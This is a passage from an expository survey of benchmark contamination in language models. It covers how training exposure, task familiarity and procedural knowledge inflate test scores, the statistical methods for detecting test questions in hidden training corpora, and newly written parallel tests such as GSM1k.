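| MBPP | None | 46.4 (whole test) | 46.4 (whole test) | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
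| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR, so the model had learned something about how MuSR's mysteries work rather than just memorizing particular ones. That knowledge did not help on True Detective, which also consists of detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for improvement on new items from the same test but not on related tests.

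The other two tests fit the pattern less well. Fine-tuning on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised scores. On MBPP, fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points and on HumanEval by 12, which looks more like learning to program. Some of the gains may also come from the solutions used for fine-tuning, because a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote them.

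A further experiment used a more realistic amount of duplication. The researchers had estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP test item. To match that rate, they wrote four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries and mixed these 500 texts into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. The model scored 66.4% on those mysteries and 54.4% on the others, compared with 50% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. A revised version of the study put the gains over the clean model at 17 and 11 points and found similar gains with two Qwen models. But the rate of four in 10,000 comes from simple programming tasks, which are common on the web. It is probably too high for long murder mysteries, of which Olmo 3's data seemed to contain none.

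### Task familiarity

A model can also benefit from task familiarity, which is practice with a test's kind of question and answer format without having seen its questions. A model that has practised on thousands of syllogisms has learned that "valid" refers only to the form of the argument and that the expected answer is a single word. A model without that practice might be just as good at logic but lose the mark by replying that some violinists probably are left-handed. Olmo 3's gain on the MuSR mysteries it had not seen is an example.

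Palavalli and colleagues compared task familiarity with contamination in an experiment on GPT-2 Large, an older model from OpenAI. They continued pre-training one copy of the model on a test's items and another copy on the same number of other items from the same dataset. They then fine-tuned both copies on a third set. The two copies scored about equally on most of the summarization and question-answering tests, so part of what researchers attribute to contamination may be familiarity with the task. These results may not hold for reasoning tests.

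Practice can also teach more than a format. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of OLMo-2-1B's training data with computer-generated school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose substantially on problems of this kind and slightly on problems that needed more steps than any in the training data. The model could not have solved these longer problems by repeating a familiar solution with new numbers.

Developers can make a model familiar with a task by choosing what goes into its training corpus. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one way to do this. The researchers embedded the practice questions that come with ten standard tests, along with 10 million web documents, and ranked the documents by similarity to the questions. They then trained a small classifier to recognize high-ranking documents and used it to filter the whole corpus, keeping the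 top 10% of the text. They did not use the test questions for ranking, and they removed documents that overlapped with the test questions.

Researchers trained more than 500 models to compare ways of selecting training text, including a method that ranks documents by their similarity to test questions and keeps the highest-ranking ones. Models trained on text selected this way needed less than half the computation to reach the same average score as models trained on a strong existing corpus. Their scores improved on nine of the ten tests, most of which cover factual knowledge, reading and common sense. Even the highest-ranking documents were only moderately similar to any test question, so near-copies do not explain the gain. A developer who filters text this way could get an ordinary transformer to score as well as one trained with twice the computation, and outsiders might attribute the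 higher score to the model's design.

Models trained on text matched to the ten tests did worse on broader skills. When the researchers matched the corpus to 39 other tests instead, the models still did at least as well on the original ten as models trained on existing corpora. The researchers also point out that developers often match text to tests implicitly, by trying a filter, training a model, looking at its test scores and adjusting the filter.

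### Term frequency

In 2022, researchers found that a model's arithmetic could depend on how often particular numbers appeared in its corpus. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters whose corpus, the Pile, is public. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile and asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" They then calculated

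performance gap = accuracy for the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy for the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 points higher on problems using the most common 10% of numbers in its training data than on those using the rarest 10%. For addition, it got 88% right, and the gap was 17 points. It was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, which appears less often in the training data. A model that had learned a general method for multiplication should do about equally well with both.

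Frequency may not have caused the whole gap, because common numbers include round ones such as 10 and 50, which are also easier to multiply. GPT-J is also a very old model that had to answer immediately, while current models can write out a long calculation first, so the size of its gap is probably a poor guide to their arithmetic.

More recent work has found a similar effect for words. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models with up to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on four corpora and used the same training recipe for each. They measured how well a corpus's vocabulary matched a test's with the cross-entropy

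H = −Σ Q(w)·log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of the words in the test, and P(w) is its share of the words in the corpus. A lower H means the corpus matches the test more closely. If "therefore" makes up 1% of a test's words and its share of the corpus doubles, its contribution to H falls by 0.01 bits. On all ten tests, models trained on a corpus with a lower H scored higher.

The corpora also differed in quality and subject matter, so Kim and colleagues varied the match within a single corpus as well. They kept different fractions of its documents, favouring those whose words best matched seven chosen tests, and trained each model on the same amount of text. Accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 points for each one-bit fall in H, while average accuracy on four other tests showed no trend. Selecting documents by their words also changes the subject matter, so word frequency may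 not be the direct cause. Kim and colleagues also scored the tests by which answer the model gave the highest probability, which is likely to be more sensitive to word frequency than marking a written argument. The gain is hard to count as reasoning because it did not extend to the four tests left out of the selection.

### Code and formal logic

Many developers include a lot of code in their training data, partly because they believe it improves reasoning. A program has to define things before using them, and its conditions have exact consequences, so learning to predict code might teach a model to track logical steps. Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical Inference Performance?* by training small models from scratch, each on about 200 million tokens of a single programming language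 or of ordinary text.

In one of their tests, Formal Logic Deduction, a model must decide whether a set of facts proves a hypothesis, disproves it or leaves it open. The model trained on Python scored 34%, and most of the other code models scored between 29% and 35%. The model trained on Wikipedia scored 14%, and two trained on general web text scored zero. Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that something in programming languages brings out logical inference.

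But guessing among the three answers would score about 33%. In the sample outputs, a model trained on web text either gave a word that was not one of the three answers or gave a proper answer and then kept repeating phrases from the prompt, which probably explains its score of zero. The code models had learned to copy the answer format from the examples in the prompt, but they showed little sign of being able to do the logic. No model got more than 7% right on the researchers' other test, a set of simple questions about short stories.

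The ranking reversed when Uchiyama and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on 10,000 logic problems with written proofs. The model trained on web text then scored 50%, compared with 34% for the one trained on Python. Anyone who compared the models only before fine-tuning would have concluded that code was better preparation for logic.

Formal logic teaches the same skills more directly. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino trained a model on symbolic proofs before it saw any ordinary text (*Logic Before Language*, August 2026). They collected 247 rules of inference from propositional logic, syllogisms and first-order logic, and used a program to chain the rules into proofs. For example, a proof of "Q or P" might use the premises "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F". The model learned to predict the next step of a proof from the premises, the steps so far and the goal.

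After training a model on about 2.5 billion tokens of proofs, the researchers discarded the parts tied to logical symbols and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The resulting model averaged 87.4% on 17 elementary language tasks, such as forming words and answering questions about a short text. A model trained only on the web text averaged 77.3%. The model that began with proofs also reached 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of web text.

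Ten points is a large difference for so little extra data, but the experiment has weaknesses. The models had only 254 million parameters. Cheng and colleagues trained each version once, so chance may account for some of the gap. They kept only tasks on which at least one model with symbolic training reached 80%, which favours symbolic training. The model that began with proofs was only 1% better on the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The researchers did not test reasoning in natural language, so nobody knows yet whether the proofs would help with it.

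Other kinds of abstract data have given mixed results. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that brief training on simple algorithmic tasks improved later training on language, code and mathematics. But when Cheng and colleagues started a model on such tasks, including sorting lists and combining sets, it averaged 76.8%, slightly below the model with no symbolic training. They used much more ordinary text than most earlier studies, so an early advantage may have faded. The choice of tasks may also matter, because *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of algorithmic data improved different skills.

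### Procedural knowledge

A document can also help a model by showing how to solve a kind of problem, even if it doesn't contain the answer to the test question. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for such documents in the training corpus of two models from the Canadian company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which gave them access to the corpus, which outsiders cannot see.

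They wanted to know how much each document had contributed to an answer. The exact way to find out is to remove the document, train the model again and see how the answer changes, which is far too expensive for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the change without retraining:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the model's error in predicting the document. The gradient ∇L describes how learning from the document changes the parameters, and ∇f describes how changing the parameters affects the answer. The matrix H describes how the total training error curves around the current parameters, which determines how far one document can move them. H is too large to compute for such models, so the researchers approximated it.

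"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" estimated how much each of 5 million documents influenced two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

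The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed a method. Twenty of the questions asked for the slope of a line through two points, which is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). For each of the 20, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included documents that explained this formula or implemented it in code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whatever the numbers, while most factual questions each depended on different documents. Code was more common among the influential documents than in the whole corpus, which is better evidence for its role in reasoning than near-chance scores on a logic test.

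Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models applied a general procedure rather than looking up stored answers. They acknowledge a serious objection, which is that their 5 million documents were only a sample, and the most influential documents, perhaps containing the answers, may have been outside it. They reply that the sample did include documents with intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and that these documents had little influence. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out. The study ignored fine-tuning data and covered only easy mathematics that the models could already do, so its conclusion may not extend to logic puzzles or competition problems.

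### Unfair advantage or ordinary learning

Few researchers would accept a score that comes from memorized answers as evidence of reasoning. Researchers disagree about scores that come from practice on similar questions, training data rich in code or proofs, or documents that teach a method.

The argument for treating these as ordinary learning is that people learn to reason in the same way. A student who has read geometry textbooks and worked through old exam papers has not cheated. Palavalli and colleagues exclude practice on a task from their definition of contamination, but note that it can undermine the claim that a model solved a task without training for it. A developer might also try to cover every common task in training, so that users rarely ask for anything unfamiliar. For many users, such a model would be as useful as one that reasoned from first principles.

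Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a legitimate aim but argue that it changes what a score means. The Olmo 3 model that gained about 20 points on MuSR did not improve on another set of detective stories, although people often read a high score on murder mysteries as a sign of general reasoning ability. They say that such gains are "confounded (and so partially shallow), not that they are illusory".

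Much of the disagreement is about how far a gain carries over to other problems, which varies. Practice on MuSR did not carry over to True Detective, while practice on school mathematics carried over slightly to longer problems. It makes sense to count a gain as reasoning to the extent that it persists with new wording, new numbers and a different test. By that standard, procedural knowledge counts most, such as the slope formula, which works for any two points with different x-values. Familiarity with one test's format counts least. There is too little evidence on code and formal logic to rank them with confidence.

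Even a legitimate gain in scores can confound a comparison of architectures if only one of the models was trained on the data that produced it. Researchers can correct for some differences in task familiarity by giving every model the same practice before the test, but they cannot easily correct for differences in the code and mathematics used in pre-training.

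## Detecting test questions in a corpus outsiders cannot read

A developer can search its own corpus for test questions. Outsiders have to look for traces of the questions in the model's behaviour, an approach computer scientists call membership inference. A text from the training data is a member, and any other text is a non-member. The tests outsiders can run depend on their access to the model. If its weights are open, they can examine everything it computes, including its internal activations. Some developers of closed models return the probability of each token, and others return only text.

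Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, so an unusually high probability is evidence that a text was in the training data. But a model also assigns high probabilities to simple or predictable text that it was not trained on. A detector therefore needs a baseline, which is an estimate of the probability the same model would assign to the text if it had not been trained on it. The methods differ mainly in where they get this baseline.

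### Perplexity and n-gram accuracy

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of t tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1. Calculating perplexity requires token probabilities, whereas n-gram accuracy can be measured from the model's text output alone. Researchers cut a question and its solution at a random point, let the model continue, and check whether its next n tokens match the original exactly.

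Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, applied both measures to 31 models. They used MATH and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Each has a training split, which developers may legitimately use, and a test split, which they should keep out of training. For a baseline, the researchers had ChatGPT write three paraphrased versions of each problem. They then calculated the relative drop

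δ = (score on originals − score on paraphrases) / score on originals

For perplexity, where lower is better, they reversed the subtraction. In their example, a model predicts 38.47% of 5-grams correctly in the original training split and 21.52% in the paraphrases, so δ is 16.95/38.47, or 44%. ChatGPT's wording may be harder for any model to predict, so they also subtracted the test split's δ from the training split's. A large positive difference suggests the model trained on the training split, and a clearly negative one suggests it trained on the test split.

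The difference was close to zero for Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama models but high for Aquila2, whose developers had reported training on GSM8K data. Xu and colleagues concluded that about half of the 31 models may have used the training splits. Training on those splits breaks no rule, but it gives a model practice that others lack.

They also looked for problems on which a model predicted the 5-gram correctly at all five cut points. Qwen-1.8B did this for 223 problems from GSM8K's training set, 67 from MATH's training set and 25 from MATH's test set, out of at most 3,000 from each. If a model had an independent one-in-five chance of predicting each 5-gram, it would get all five right on about one problem in 3,000. The chances are not really independent, because some solutions are formulaic, but 223 is hard to explain without memorization.

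The method cannot distinguish a model that trained on both splits from one that trained on neither, because the difference is near zero in both cases. N-gram accuracy also fails if a developer reformats the problems. For example, Aquila2-34B's training data accidentally included the entire GSM8K test split, but its n-gram accuracy was poor because it wrote "The answer is" where the published solutions have "####".

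Paraphrased baselines can also produce false alarms. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes answer the original question correctly and fail on a paraphrase, and that the reverse is also common. A gap on one problem may therefore come from ordinary sensitivity to wording.

### Min-K% probability

Min-K% does without a separate baseline. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Their method takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages the logarithms:

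Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E least probable tokens

Min-K% Prob tests whether a model was trained on a text by averaging the log probabilities of the k% least probable tokens. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) sets k to 20, so only two tokens count in a ten-token sentence. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the score is about −4.3. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is about −1.4, and the method is more likely to classify the sentence as training data. It needs token probabilities but not the model's weights or a second model. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), its typical error is to flag unseen text that consists of common words.

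To test the method, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA, which contains 394 Wikipedia articles on events from before 2017 as members and 394 on events after the start of 2023 as non-members. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Min-K% averaged 0.72 over five models, compared with 0.67 for perplexity.

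They also continued the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 27 million tokens that included 200 questions from each of several tests, then tested whether the method could distinguish these from 200 left-out questions from the same tests. The average AUC was 0.86, barely above the 0.84 for perplexity. The conditions favoured detection because little other training followed and the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the weights, was high. At a tenth of that rate, the AUC on a test of yes-or-no questions fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

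### Membership inference on pre-training data

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested five methods on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, has a held-out portion, so the researchers could draw members and non-members from the same sources. Almost every AUC was below 0.6, and many were close to 0.5. The main exception was code from GitHub, where some methods reached about 0.7.

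They then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created in August 2023 or later, after the Pile's Wikipedia data. The table gives the AUCs for the largest model.

| Method | What it measures | Non-members from the same period | Later non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average surprise per token, as in perplexity | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | Loss minus another model's loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |
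| Min-K% | The least probable tokens | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Compression | Loss divided by the text's compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbours | Loss minus the loss on slightly altered copies | 0.520 | 0.626 |

The model and its training data were the same in both columns, so the improvement came from the choice of non-members. Later articles mention new people, events and terms, which makes them harder to predict. On average, 14% of the seven-word sequences in these articles appeared anywhere in the training data, compared with more than 30% for non-members from the same period. A detector can therefore score well by identifying an article's date.

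WikiMIA has the same flaw, and *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) traced the apparent success of Min-K% to differences in dates. Researchers still use WikiMIA, for example to evaluate *Gap-K%* (2026), a newer detector. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) points out that an updated version of the dataset probably has the same problem. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used Min-K% to argue that its own reasoning test was largely absent from models' training data. Given Duan and colleagues' results, a low Min-K% score is weak evidence for that.

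Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the near-chance results. Developers usually train on each text about once, in a corpus so large that a single text leaves little trace. The boundary between members and non-members is also blurred, because a new document often repeats phrases from old ones.

More computation improves membership inference, but only to a point. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models for comparison with models of up to 1 billion parameters, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

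The best-controlled evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the mid-training of AI2's OLMo 2 1B with the same text in the same order, except that they inserted new documents. They paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of the 7,814 pairs. AI2's original model, trained without the inserted documents, served as an almost perfect baseline that no real auditor would have.

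For documents inserted once, methods without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. Comparison with the twin reached an AUC of 0.767, but caught only 3.8% of members at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of non-members. Combining evidence from many documents makes detection easier. With 13 matched pairs, a test at the 5% significance level had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection.

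This approach seems promising for tests with hundreds of questions, but it requires comparable questions from outside the training data and a reference model close to the one under study. When Banaei and colleagues used the published model from just before mid-training as the reference, they needed 87 pairs instead of 13. Their documents were mostly papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts. A short logic question probably leaves less evidence, since Shi and colleagues found that longer texts were easier to detect.

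### The ordering test

A benchmark's own questions can supply the baseline if their order is arbitrary. Test authors publish the questions in a file, and a model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They join the questions in their published order, calculate the log-probability of the whole sequence, and repeat the calculation with the questions shuffled. This takes token probabilities but no weights. With m shuffles, the p-value is

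p = (number of shuffles with a higher log-probability than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose a model assigns a log-probability of −41,200 to a test in its published order, and assigns 99 shuffled versions values between −41,290 and −41,215. No shuffled version scores higher, so p = (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01. If the model had not trained on the file, the published order would be one of 100 arbitrary orders, with a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. If four shuffled versions had scored higher, p would be 5/100 = 0.05.

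With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01, however strong the evidence is. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the test into blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. If five blocks gave differences of 3, 1, 2, 4 and 0, the mean would be 2 and its standard error 0.71, giving t = 2.83 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.024.

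To measure the detection test's sensitivity, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten inserted benchmarks of roughly 500 to 1,500 questions each. The block version of the test missed all three benchmarks that appeared once in the training data, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. For benchmarks that appeared ten or more times, p was below one in a billion. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

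They then tested four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B, and found little evidence of contamination. On GSM8K, the p-values were between 0.51 and 0.77. The lowest p-value on any benchmark, 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, is borderline given that they ran about 30 tests.

The p-value is valid only if every order of the questions is equally plausible in advance. If the test's creators sorted the questions by topic or numbered them, a model might assign the published order a higher probability without having trained on it. Oren and colleagues checked for this with BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical literature, and found no significant results.

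*MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the ordering test on multilingual benchmarks and flagged fine-tuned 7B models from Google, Meta and Mistral at the 0.001 level. One of these benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, its order is not arbitrary, and a model could favor that order without having trained on the file. But the test did not flag the base version of Google's Gemma, which is some evidence against this explanation for Gemma.

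False negatives are probably the bigger problem. The test misses contamination if a developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the questions entered the corpus one at a time or as paraphrases.

### Paraphrase, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Detectors that use token probabilities do not need an exact copy of the file, but even small edits can defeat them. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each training text with a random one. At a threshold that would flag 10% of texts outside the training data, the reference-model method flagged fewer than 1% of the altered training texts. The random token was so improbable that it outweighed the evidence from the rest of the text.

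Paraphrases that read naturally weaken detection less. Shi and colleagues found that Min-K% did almost as well on paraphrased WikiMIA articles, but this is weak evidence of robustness because paraphrasing an article about a 2015 event doesn't change the event's date. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports a larger loss. For 32-token texts, the average AUC of Min-K% over five models fell from 0.62, already not far above chance, to 0.58.

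*DVD* (2026) proposes a detector for models trained on paraphrased test questions. The detector samples many answers to one question and measures how much the difficulty of their least probable tokens varies. The idea is that a contaminated model alternates between following a memorized answer and drifting away from it, which produces unusually high variance. But the researchers contaminated their models through fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to a paraphrase in a pre-training corpus.

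Fine-tuning can also hide earlier contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, a short period of reinforcement learning made contaminated questions much harder to detect but left most of the gain in scores. By contrast, Banaei and colleagues found that 89% of the average effect on the inserted documents' probabilities remained after they applied AI2's full fine-tuning recipe to both of their models. But they had the twin for comparison and the exact documents to score.

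Contamination during reinforcement learning leaves little for the usual detectors to find. This training rewards the model's own correct answers, so it does not directly raise the probability the model assigns to the question or to any published solution. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods performed close to chance in this setting.

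Their alternative, Self-Critique, has the model solve a problem, shows it the solution and asks for a different one. At every token of both answers, it calculates the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over every possible next token v

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. If both answers have similar sequences of entropies, the model has probably followed the same reasoning despite the instruction. Tao and colleagues treat this as a sign of contamination. The method requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which few developers of closed models provide.

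Self-Critique improved the AUC by up to 30% over earlier methods on competition mathematics and logic puzzles. However, each mathematics comparison used only the 30 problems from one year of the AIME competition, 15 that the researchers trained on and 15 that they did not.

Access to a model's weights does not yet solve the problem either. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognize contaminated questions from a model's internal activations. One result looked significant at p = 0.0075, but p rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for uncertainty in the baseline. The method gave no positive result even on deliberately contaminated models.

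Test writers can prepare new questions so that training on them can be detected later. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes rewording questions so that they contain more words from a secret list. A model that trained on them will tend to predict those words slightly too often, and a statistical test for this excess gives a p-value.

*STAMP Your Content* (2025) proposes publishing one rewording of each question, keeping others private, and checking whether a model has lower perplexity on the published ones. This works only if the public and private versions would be equally predictable to a model trained on neither. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) found that STAMP's false positive rate on a large multiple-choice test reached 15.8%, against a nominal rate of 5%. Neither paper's method works for questions that are already public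 in their original wording.

### Reading data proportions from a tokenizer

Outsiders can sometimes estimate the make-up of a corpus even when they cannot identify individual texts. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates it from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Many developers publish their tokenizers, even for closed models, so that customers can estimate costs.

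Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. A developer starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token and repeats. The resulting ordered list of merges shows which pair was most frequent at each step.

Suppose the sample is a mixture of English and code, and a is the share of code. In English, "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times per 1,000 pairs, and a semicolon followed by a new line never occurs. In code, the figures are 5 and 20. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, then

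20a ≥ 30(1 − a) + 5a

so a must be at least 2/3. Every merge gives many such inequalities, one for each pair that it beat. Hayase and colleagues count the pairs in their own samples of each language or type of text, then use linear programming to find the proportions that violate the inequalities least.

On tokenizers with known data, the method's typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages and about 1.3 points for five types of English text, which share most of their vocabulary. The method does worse when the researchers' samples differ from the developer's. It also requires the order of the merges, which a vocabulary alone does not include, as *Train It and Forget It* (2025) notes.

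Hayase and colleagues estimate that 63% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. These figures describe the tokenizers' training text, which may differ from the models'. For the first Llama model's tokenizer, they estimate 23% books and 11% English web text, whereas Meta reported that the model's pre-training corpus was 4.5% books and 82% text from two web collections. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on other text, although *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Llama's tokenizer as trained on the model's pre-training data.

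Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-4 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-3.5, so the estimate of 63% code cannot reveal any difference between their corpora. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer come from GPT-3.5's. Developers usually fix the tokenizer before pre-training, so it provides no information about the worked solutions added in mid-training.

*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) calls such estimates of proportions coarse-grained and explores estimates for individual tokens. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) finds that rare vocabulary entries can indicate whether a particular dataset was in the tokenizer's training text. For now, the estimated proportions could roughly indicate that one developer used more code than another, but they cannot show how much reasoning text each used, which a comparison of architectures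 requires.

### Positive and negative results when comparing two models

A positive result from a test with a sound baseline is good evidence that a model trained on the questions. It does not show how much the model gained, because later training can erase the benefit of early copies, so researchers cannot correct the comparison by subtracting a few points from the contaminated model's score. It is safer to drop the affected questions for both models or choose another test. The main finding of *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), stated in its title, is some reassurance about rankings. But a researcher who wants to attribute a five-point gap to an architecture needs the size of the gap to be right as well as its direction.

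A model that a detector doesn't flag may still have trained on the test. Suppose half of all models trained on a certain test, and a detector catches 30% of these and falsely flags 5% of the others. Of 200 models, it would miss 70 of the 100 contaminated ones and pass 95 of the 100 clean ones. A model that passes therefore still has a 42% chance (70/165) of being contaminated, down from 50%. If two models both pass, and their chances are independent, the probability that exactly one of them trained on the test is 49%, compared with 50% before the detector ran.

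A model that passes the ordering test may still have trained on the test questions, so it cannot be assumed to be a clean control for a model that fails. A model that trained on the published file could fail, while a rival that trained on paraphrases of every question would pass.

A negative result is more useful when researchers report what their method could have detected. Oren and colleagues say their results make it unlikely that most of the test sets appeared more than two to ten times in the models' training data. This limit is informative, but it covers only copies with the questions in their published order, not training on similar questions.

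## Testing models on new and altered questions

A researcher who cannot tell whether a model trained on a test can give it different questions. A model cannot have memorized the answer to a question that someone wrote after its training ended. If the model also takes the old test, the two scores give an estimate of how much it gained from having seen the old questions, which a detector does not provide:

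old score − new score = gain specific to the old questions + difference in difficulty + chance

Researchers want to know how much of the score gap between the two tests comes from the model having seen one test's questions in training, but they can observe only the total gap. They therefore have to make the two tests equally hard, or correct for the difference in difficulty, and use enough questions to keep the effect of chance small.

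### A newly written parallel test

The school word problems in GSM8K have been public since 2021, so many models have probably trained on some of them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a replacement with 1,205 new problems. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

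To match the difficulty of GSM8K, the researchers showed each writer three of its problems and asked for a new one that took the same number of steps. The writers could not use a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the answers differed. This check and a final audit reduced the set from 2,108 problems to 1,375. Because models make more mistakes with large numbers, the researchers dropped another 170 to make the sizes of the answers match those in GSM8K.

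GSM8K and GSM1k seem about equally hard. People who tried to pick out one GSM1k problem mixed with four from GSM8K succeeded 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K also scored about the same on both.

The largest drop was 8 points. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems. At that level of accuracy, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points in one model could be due to chance. But almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, which is hard to attribute to chance. The leading models of 2024, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, did about equally well on both tests.

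Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral removed the test from the training data of that model alone. They think it's more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones. The lack of a drop therefore suggests that the model gained little from any exposure to the test, but it doesn't show that the test was absent from the training data. When comparing scores, how much a model gained from the test matters more than whether it saw the test.

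If memorization caused the drops, they should be larger in models that assign a high probability to GSM8K's text, which is what likelihood-based detectors look for. The rank correlation between this probability and the size of the drop was 0.36 (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract reports 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would mean a considerably stronger relationship, but its analysis reports it as the correlation itself.

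There were also clear exceptions. A version of Mistral-7B trained on synthetic mathematics data had one of the largest drops but assigned the test a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose training data are public and include a few GSM8K problems, assigned it a high probability and had almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training problems similar to GSM8K's, or used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release. Either practice could raise a model's GSM8K score even if the model never trained on the test.

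### Generated variants

Writing a thousand problems by hand is slow, and they stop being new once someone publishes them. A program can instead produce as many variants of an old problem as researchers need. In one GSM8K problem, 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls add up to 62 toys, so there are 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 bouncy balls. A template replaces the numbers with variables, and the program fills in new values and calculates the answer.

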